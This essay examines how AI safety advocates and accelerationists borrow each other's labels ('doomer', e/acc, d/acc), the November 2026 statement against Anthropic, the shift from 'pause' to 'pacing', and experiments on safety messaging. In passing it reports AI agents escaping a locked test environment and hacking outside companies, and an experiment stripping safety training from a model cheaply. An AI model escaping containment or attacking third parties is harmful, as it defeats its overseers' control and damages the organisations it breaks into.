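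Funding and coordination matter when people count how many experts or groups hold an opinion. If 300 organisations depend on one donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of 300 organisations that reached the same view separately, because the donor may have chosen them for holding it. The same is true of dozens of accounts whose owners work for, or take money from, a few investors. Tech Policy Press argued that safety advocates come from many countries and disciplines and have differing financial interests in AI, which makes it harder to trace their warnings to a single motive. That answers the charge better than denying the funding would, though hundreds of groups with overlapping donors are still not fully independent.

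The discount does not apply to arguments and facts that people can check for themselves. Coxon made claims about how two companies behave, which colleagues could confirm or deny, and several of them called his account broadly accurate. They could not confirm his forecast about superintelligence in the same way, however sincere they were.

Accelerationists deserve the same treatment. One of Johnston's nine lines of attack, that existing liability law can replace new regulation, is a serious proposal even if investors were paying everyone who posted it in September. Courts already make companies pay for many kinds of harm, which encourages companies to be careful. The objection is that the threat of a lawsuit works poorly against a disaster that would cost more than the company owns or leave nobody alive to sue.

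## Who adopted whose terms

Each camp has also taken words from the other, in at least four ways. Some people adopt a hostile label as their own name. Others use an opponent's word neutrally for convenience, as some staff of safety organisations do with "doomer". A group can copy the pattern of an opponent's name, as e/acc did with effective altruism. It can also redirect an opponent's accusation at someone else.

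Someone who copies the other side's naming pattern admits only that the name was catchy. Someone who adopts the other side's label accepts the category it names, and someone who reuses the other side's charge accepts that the conduct it describes is wrong.

### What experiments on reappropriation found

*The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013), by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues, reports ten experiments on derogatory terms such as "queer" and "bitch". Some tested what makes people willing to call themselves by such a term. Participants were more willing when they thought of their group as powerful, but thinking of themselves as individually powerful made no difference.

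In other experiments, people felt more powerful after applying the term to themselves, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. Observers also judged the word less negative, apparently because the speaker seemed more powerful. Galinsky and colleagues found none of these effects for descriptive labels such as "woman" or for majority labels such as "straight".

It is doubtful that these conditions hold for "doomer". Some speakers use the word as an insult and others as a plain description, but the experiments found an effect only for insults. The experiments also involved groups that have long had low status. Safety advocates include rich donors and the heads of major laboratories, so they aren't obviously the weaker party.

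"Doomer" also describes what a person believes. A gay man who calls himself queer removes some of the word's contempt and still describes himself accurately. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% who calls herself a doomer may also remove some of the contempt, but many listeners will think she expects disaster. In the 2023 forum debate about the word, the participant who argued against adopting it accepted that it might lose its sting, much as "rats" had when applied to rationalists.

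### People who call themselves doomers

In his August 2023 post, Emmett Shear used "doomer" for his opinion on human-level AI and "e/acc" for his opinion on technology in general. He doesn't seem to have been joining either group.

Waite reprinted Shear's post but summed it up by saying only that Shear had "dubbed himself a 'doomer'". The summary left out the half about e/acc, where Shear said he agreed with accelerationists about nearly everything else.

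Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, uses the word more cheerfully. He calls himself a doomer, has put his p(doom) at about 50%, and invites people who disagree to argue with him. His use is closer to what Galinsky and colleagues studied, because he makes the insult part of a public identity. A participant in the 2023 forum debate said that people on Twitter sometimes also called themselves doomers, to save characters or to reclaim the word, usually after somebody had used it against them.

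Organisations have been more careful than individuals about calling themselves "doomers". Leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI, Humans in Control and Sapiens First all signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest against the AI company Anthropic in November 2026, and none of these groups has "doom" in its name. A group that lobbies legislators has less to gain from sounding hopeless than a podcast, which can attract listeners with a provocative title.

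Even fewer people have adopted "decel", and no prominent safety advocate seems to use it regularly to describe themselves. That is unsurprising, since the word implies a general hostility to technology that most of them deny.

### D/acc and the claim to optimism

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, made the most deliberate borrowing when he proposed "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

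Buterin observes that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier. Where defence is easy, he argues, people can protect themselves without a powerful ruler, as in mountainous Switzerland. He therefore wants builders to speed up defensive technologies in particular, such as cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics, more secure software, and tools that help readers spot misleading claims. He makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thinks could displace humans as the dominant species, and he put his p(doom) at about 10%.

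Buterin told supporters of e/acc that d/acc was a more selective subspecies of their own movement, but he presented it to effective altruists as a rebranding of "differential technology development", their existing idea that people should develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. The name e/acc had parodied effective altruism's, and Buterin used the /acc suffix for an idea that effective altruists already held.

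Buterin's d/acc programme was cautious despite its accelerationist suffix. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he favoured making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This went well beyond the best-known demand of the people called decels, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. The name still fits in part, because Buterin shares e/acc's distrust of central power and wants defensive technology partly so that fear of disaster does not become an excuse for such power.

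His title was also a reply to Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which had appeared six weeks earlier. Jack Clark of Anthropic later put "technological optimism" in the title of a speech about fear, and Rao made an explicitly "accelerationist" case for slower AI development. It is less clear that safety advocates borrowed the optimism itself. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that later became MIRI, aiming to hasten superintelligent AI, and only later concluded that such AI would probably be lethal. People with that history were enthusiastic about technology two decades before e/acc existed, and after 2023 they had a reason to say so in their titles.

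### Accelerationists and "safety"

Accelerationists have borrowed less obviously from safety advocates. One of e/acc's founders called alignment "reliability engineering", which accepts part of the problem safety advocates describe but replaces their word with a term that suggests an ordinary technical task.

Opponents of strict rules have been readier to use "safety". In July 2024, while Meta was opposing SB 1047, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives because more people could inspect it. He was using safety to defend open models, which many safety advocates consider dangerous. This is weak evidence of borrowing, though, because hardly anyone opposes safety, and engineers used the word long before people worried about extinction did. Some accelerationists preferred to avoid the word. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD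 Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

"P(doom)", the safety advocates' term, is a clearer case of one side adopting the other's language. When Andreessen puts his P(doom) at zero, he rejects their estimates but accepts that the question has a numerical answer. Guillaume Verdon conceded less by declining to give a figure.

The closest thing to a reclaimed insult on this side is "accelerationism". The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the term around 2010 to attack theorists who hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it, and some of his targets adopted it. The founders of e/acc took it up in 2022, after others had already reclaimed it.

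### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, members of both camps signed the same accusation against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published it a day before the company's shares began trading (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The accusation took its title from "Misanthropic", Elon Musk's favourite insult for the company (Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*).

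The statement's signatories say Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject "its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to an introductory note, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

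The 92 people listed on the site at launch included safety advocates such as Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and three leaders of PauseAI groups. Verdon signed too, with "Beff Jezos" in brackets after his name. So did the programmer George Hotz, the open-source investor Joseph Jacks, and Émile Torres, who has attacked both camps. Most of the others were academics, writers and lawyers, among them Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported for a Swiss news site that about 430 people had signed by the evening after the launch. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

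Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Dellinger thought they could sign together because the text was so vague. It is vague about remedies and contains no call for a pause, law or boycott. But it is precise in places, and that precision helps explain who could sign.

The first sentence attributes the warning to Anthropic. Signatories can therefore endorse it whether they think self-improving AI could kill everyone or think the danger is imaginary, because they are agreeing only that the company doesn't act on its own words. A charge of recklessness requires that the accused knew of a risk and took it without good reason. The attribution supplies the first part, and the phrase "in the name of the greater good" supplies the second by dismissing the company's reason.

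The joint text uses "reckless" to describe an attempt to gain power, which accelerationists can condemn without wanting slower AI. The Center for AI Safety's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), applies the word to building self-improving AI as well as to consolidating power. Verdon would have found that wording harder to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes different wording, about curbing the company's political influence, which may come from an earlier draft.

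The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers two opposite complaints about Anthropic. According to Dellinger, Verdon fears that the company will use regulatory capture to lock other developers into safety requirements. The Center for AI Safety complains that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. If Anthropic did what Aguirre asks, it would confirm Verdon's fear.

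Many safety advocates had become angrier about Anthropic's lobbying a month earlier, when someone leaked its draft of a federal AI bill. The head of its federal affairs team replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), whose newsletter is sympathetic to safety advocates, still objected that the company was content to start negotiations from a poor compromise.

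That October, however, the blogger Scott Alexander was still defending the laboratories against the older capture charge. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he called it clearly false that companies warn of extinction to shut out rivals. His evidence included a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. His position is compatible with the safety advocates' complaint about "self-serving regulation", since a company could believe in the danger and still lobby for rules that suit it. But a reader who sees them sign it may well think that David Sacks was right all along.

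The evidence for the charge of racing is fairly strong. The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's disclosure, in its filing for the share sale, that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The company also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February. However, Anthropic told investors about the risk rather than hiding it, and Dario Amodei had publicly asked for a slower pace in September. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), was unsure whether being safer than the competition could justify building such a dangerous machine. He insisted that anyone who relies on that defence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary, and argued that Anthropic does not.

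Some people who shared the complaint didn't sign. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly released models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement "too strong for my taste". Hendrycks said that numerous safety groups agreed privately but feared losing relationships or future funding, and that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". He didn't name the groups, so nobody can check how many there were. If he is right, non-profit watchdogs can be captured as well as regulators. Either way, one of the leading safety advocates has taken up the accelerationists' favourite charge and extended it to his own side.

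### Which side borrowed more

| Kind of borrowing | By safety advocates | By accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile label as own name | "Doomer" (Shear, Shapira) | "Accelerationist", though others had reclaimed it first |
| Neutral use | "Doomer" as office shorthand | "P(doom)" (Andreessen) |
| Naming pattern | d/acc, from e/acc | e/acc, from effective altruism |
| Charge aimed at a new target | Capture, against firms that block or weaken rules | Recklessness, against those who delay AI and against Anthropic |

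Safety advocates seem to have borrowed more names, perhaps because they never agreed on one of their own. The two sides seem to have borrowed accusations about equally, since each took one of the other's and used it against new targets.

The examples don't support a much stronger conclusion. They come from well-known people whose posts and essays attracted attention, and a few hundred ordinary accounts might show a different balance. On the accelerationist side, the MisAnthropic Statement had only a handful of recognisable signatories at its launch, and neither Andreessen nor Sacks was among them. The result also depends on how one classifies people between the camps. Buterin calls d/acc a kind of e/acc. If one accepts that description, d/acc could count as a term an accelerationist borrowed from effective altruism, which would remove much of the safety advocates' lead in borrowed names.

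## Whether counterframing changed how safety claims are made

Safety advocates have changed their wording several times since 2022, though not always because of their opponents. A movement can borrow its opponents' words and keep all its own claims, so hostile framing has a deeper effect when it changes what people claim about a danger or what they want done about it.

### Tests for a forced change

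New wording is good evidence that opponents forced a change if it meets three conditions:

- It appeared after the attack.
- It answers the attack, for example by denying a charge or dropping a word that opponents had mocked.
- Events, new evidence or a new audience don't explain it better.

Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part. After the release of ChatGPT, researchers who had written for a small forum began advising governments, and they would have needed plainer language even if nobody had called them doomers. The conditions also miss some real effects. An advocate who tires of insults and stops posting leaves no new wording to examine, and one who expects ridicule may soften a claim before anyone attacks it.

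### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "AI notkilleveryoneism" was an attempt to name only the work of preventing extinction. MIRI published a post using the phrase on 21 March 2023, with "alignment" in brackets as an explanation (MIRI, 2023). This was a month after the earliest known articles about "AGI doomers", when e/acc was still a small online group, so accelerationists had had little time to influence how safety advocates described their work.

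The phrase was a response to changes in what other words meant. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a 2022 forum post, pointed out that engineers could already build AI that was "safe" in the sense of not destroying the world. The hard part was making a system that was both safe and powerful enough to matter. The post said "alignment" was losing its meaning too.

Yudkowsky later explained the objection in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). He said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks use it to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. He guessed that people who study AI bias were broadening every term for the first project to end it. He therefore suspected critics of present-day harms, rather than accelerationists, of manipulating the language. Mike Solana, who had defended e/acc, agreed with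 him and called the confusion of terms "totally absurd".

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti the opposite. She said that work on AI safety had always covered a broad range of harms and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. A comment, evidently by Paul Christiano, on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* makes a similar point about "alignment". Stuart Russell had used "value alignment" for matching a machine's goals to human values, and MIRI's early definition was an AI that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Both are much broader than not killing everyone. Christiano blamed the confusion on a community that was bad at defining its terms, though he found the new phrase amusing and had some sympathy for it.

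The history is disputed, but the phrase made the claim blunter. An advocate who wanted to stop sounding like a doomer would be unlikely to choose a name containing "kill everyone".

### National security and China

Since 2025 Anthropic has often presented its proposals as ways to keep the United States ahead of China. That December Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee under the title "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership". Three days later *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei had met administration officials to mend relations. One point of agreement was the importance of America and its democratic allies "winning the AI race".

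Although both events came within two months of David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture and could look like a retreat from talk of catastrophe, Anthropic was already appealing to American AI leadership before he made it. Amodei discussed American AI leadership and "strategic competition" in March 2025, at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. That summer, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership". Sacks may have led the company to use this argument more often.

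The argument had also appeared earlier in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses represented the technology industry. They used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation, and called the alternatives anything from infeasible to anti-American. Anyone who wanted to influence Washington had a reason to sound patriotic well before October 2025, and a stronger one once Donald Trump returned to office.

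A broader version of the hypothesis is harder to dismiss. Accelerationists had long argued that regulation would hand the lead to China, and talk of national security answers that argument. In October 2025 Amodei wrote that the real danger to American leadership was selling China chips that it could not make itself, not a state law that applied only to the largest companies. This uses the accelerationists' own argument against those who want to sell the chips. But Amodei also seems to believe it, since he gives the risk of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to pause. He has a commercial motive too, because restricting chips holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These motives could explain the wording without any pressure from hostile framing.

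### Anthropic's statement of October 2025

The clearest case of a forced change is Amodei's reply to Sacks, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). It appeared on 21 October, a week after Sacks's accusation, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that the accusation had prompted it. Amodei didn't name Sacks but wrote of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic.

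Amodei then answered the charge of harming start-ups by saying that tens of thousands of them were customers, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. He answered the charge of political bias by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Anthropic model less biased than most competitors' models. 404 Media headlined its article *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei also listed the company's ties to the administration, including a $200 million defence agreement and an energy summit he had attended with Trump, and he opened and closed by praising remarks by Vice-President JD Vance.

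Sacks's attack explains the statement better than any other event in AI that week. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covered the statement as part of the same quarrel, in which Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, had defended Anthropic.

Safety claims changed mostly in emphasis. Amodei wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. Eight days earlier, his co-founder Jack Clark had published a speech comparing AI to real creatures in a dark bedroom. But Amodei withdrew none of Anthropic's positions, and he defended its support for SB 53 and its opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1.

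The reassuring tone also did not last. Within a year, Amodei was warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Anthropic had spoken more softly to the White House for a while when it was under attack from it, so hostile framing had a real but fairly small effect.

### Distance from effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have also tried to distance the company from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote a 2025 Wired article in which Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide the company's model Claude, said the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

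Trump's allies circulated their memo about effective altruism in September 2026, so it can't have prompted these remarks. Earlier hostility could have, because accelerationists had been calling effective altruism a cult since 2023. But its donor Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud that year, was a more famous embarrassment to the movement. A company with business customers would have wanted to avoid that association even if e/acc had never existed.

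The remarks also contain no claims about AI. Askell could have made hers whether her p(doom) was 1% or 50%. If opponents did force this change, they altered who the warnings seemed to come from without changing the warnings themselves.

### From "pause" to "pacing"

The signatories of the 2023 open letter asked for a "pause". In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies began to speak of "pacing" instead, which sounds milder because it implies that development continues.

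Anthropic was still using the older word, "pause", on 4 June, when it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Quartz (2026) quotes a CNN interview in which the problem was compared to having no brake pedal. Anthropic did not ask for one laboratory to pause immediately, arguing that this would only change who was in the lead. On 13 June, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by describing how dangerous they were.

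On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

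The order of events is consistent with criticism having forced a change in wording. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism, critics complained of doom marketing, and the gentler term "pacing" followed. The term also suits anyone who wants to avoid being called a decel. In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress, and recalled that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

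Events explain the demand itself much better. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 21 July, a week before the employees' statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because of that incident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

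The employees probably chose "pace" over "pause" because they needed wording they could all agree on; those events don't explain the choice. The signatories worked for competing companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that they wanted the means to slow down "if future risks require it". Many people who would not sign a request to stop development will sign a request for the means to slow it.

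Whether "pacing" is a retreat also depends on whose earlier position it is compared with. It is milder than what signatories of the 2023 letter wanted, but tougher than Amodei's position at the time. He writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were so weak that using them to study the dangers of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He moved towards a slowdown in the same years that accelerationists were attacking people for wanting one. The typical call for a slowdown may have become milder simply because more moderate people joined in.

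Amodei's demands also grew during the hostile campaign of autumn 2026. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law with risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He noted that the White House had by then recommended something like his earlier proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

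The essay's tone still annoyed some of Amodei's allies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei seems to feel obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts rather than argues that all will be well if everyone does their job. Amodei may write this way to avoid being called a doomer, but he had published a long essay on AI's benefits in 2024, before the White House turned on his company, and he dates his interest in those benefits to his years as a biologist.

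### Advocates who did not soften

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, after opponents had called them doomers for more than two years, and the title does little to avoid the label. In the critical review *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) groups the book with the scenario "AI 2027" and reads both as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He traces their reasoning to a much older chain of claims, in which an intelligence explosion, described by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, produces a superintelligence with lethal goals.

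Other critics treated the book as central to the movement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that AI safety has no standard argument to answer, and called the book the closest thing to one. They say their own critics think their work will destroy the world. A New York Times profile, reproduced in part by Currier (2025), called Yudkowsky a "Prophet of Doom" in its headline. The reporter recalled Yudkowsky telling him, when they first met, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

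Yudkowsky and his co-author wrote their book for the general public, which might have tempted them to sound more moderate. Nothing suggests that they needed insults to provoke them into using stronger language. According to the Times, Yudkowsky had been saying much the same for two decades.

Some advocates also kept the word "pause". The day after Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America was serious. He proposed then negotiating an international slowdown, and resuming development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, development should go as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shares Amodei's concern about China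 but sees it mainly as a reason to negotiate.

In these cases, the people who softened their tone depended more on officials and investors. Anthropic sells to the government and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while MIRI and the AI Futures Project do neither. This suggests that such dependence affects tone more than insults on X do, though a handful of well-known cases can't establish it.

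### Counting a change on LessWrong

Well-known cases may be unusual, so it helps to look at larger collections of text. LessWrong, the rationalist forum that Yudkowsky founded, has been a centre of discussion about AI risk for over a decade. Researchers compared 884 posts there from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

The researchers first read a sample of posts closely and identified two ways of discussing risk. "Abstract" posts were about future disasters, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity while pursuing some other goal. "Tangible" posts were about what people could do with existing systems, such as writing malware. A program then classified each post by comparing it with 32 sample sentences of each kind. On 40 posts that people had classified by hand, the program matched their agreed classification 85% of the time.

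The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT appeared. A stricter analysis, which excluded the posts the program classified with the least confidence, showed a moderate shift in the same direction (0.41 standard deviations). The change around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was smaller (0.29). Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not simply divided into two groups.

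The shift looks like a response to events. ChatGPT gave people a real system to examine, and several of the new posts reported experiments. One showed that anyone could remove the safety training from a downloadable model for under $200. If hostile labels had caused the shift, one might expect it to be larger after March 2023, when the pause letter made safety advocates much more visible, than after November 2022. This comparison is weak evidence, because the months just before GPT-4 already included the effect of ChatGPT. The researchers also measured what people wrote about, not how they answered opponents, and posts on a forum for insiders are poor evidence of changes in what those insiders tell the public.

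Companies' public documents would be a better place to look for a change in safety claims. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that they described risk as broad and urgent but left it unclear who would be accountable. The paper was about how companies use the idea of safety, so it did not compare the wording before and after an attack. A study that made this comparison could apply all three conditions to far more text than a few essays by Amodei.

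### Experiments on safety messages

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If that were true, advocates would have a good reason to change their message, whoever raised the objection. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

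Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every topic. Participants then rated various harms. The table gives the estimated effects of the extinction headlines.

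| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harm if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, and a dash means the study did not use that scale. The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The only sign of distraction was a 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

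Hoes was unsympathetic to the warnings. In a response titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a safety advocate objects that she announced the result on X by contrasting present harms with "sci-fi doom", but adds that any bias on her part would have favoured the opposite finding. The experiments don't fully answer the critics, who also complain that extinction takes up journalists' attention, legislators' time and research money. Participants read five headlines, which can't show the effects on any of these.

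A second study gives advocates a better reason to change their message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

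Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may make most people defensive.

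Trippenbach and colleagues want limits on AI and hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for them. An advocate who follows their advice will talk less about extinction for reasons unrelated to being called a doomer. To outsiders, this would look much like a retreat from the extinction argument, and opponents could accuse the advocate of hiding their real agenda.

The survey measured only how persuasive each message was compared with the others, so a message could come last and still persuade people. The ranking may also have changed since October 2025. Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience on X, which suggests that such messages can hold the public's attention.

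Neither study included a warning attributed to a "doomer", so neither measured the label's effect. Researchers could measure it with a simple experiment, showing all participants the same warning but describing its author as a "doomer" to half of them and as a "computer scientist" to the rest. If the label made people trust the warning less, advocates would have a practical reason to avoid the label.

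### Polls during the September campaign

In September 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking "doomerism" and effective altruism, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and wondered whether they might give effective altruism its biggest platform yet.

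The poll does not show that the campaign backfired. The campaign was a response to Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and other lab heads' calls for a slowdown, all of which could have raised concern even if the White House had not responded. If, to use invented figures, 50% of Americans had seen such a risk in August, and the warnings had then added 18 points while the campaign took away 5, the September poll would have found 63%. The campaign would have appeared to backfire even though it had reduced concern.

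It is also unclear how much concern rose. Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, which is close to 63%, but those polls used a different question and some were conducted in other countries. A national figure could also hide opposite movements. If Trump's supporters became less worried and his opponents more so, the campaign would have succeeded with the people most likely to listen to it.

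To measure the campaign's effect, pollsters would need to have asked the same people the same question before and after it, and recorded who had seen the attacks. Researchers could also show the White House's posts to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about the risk.
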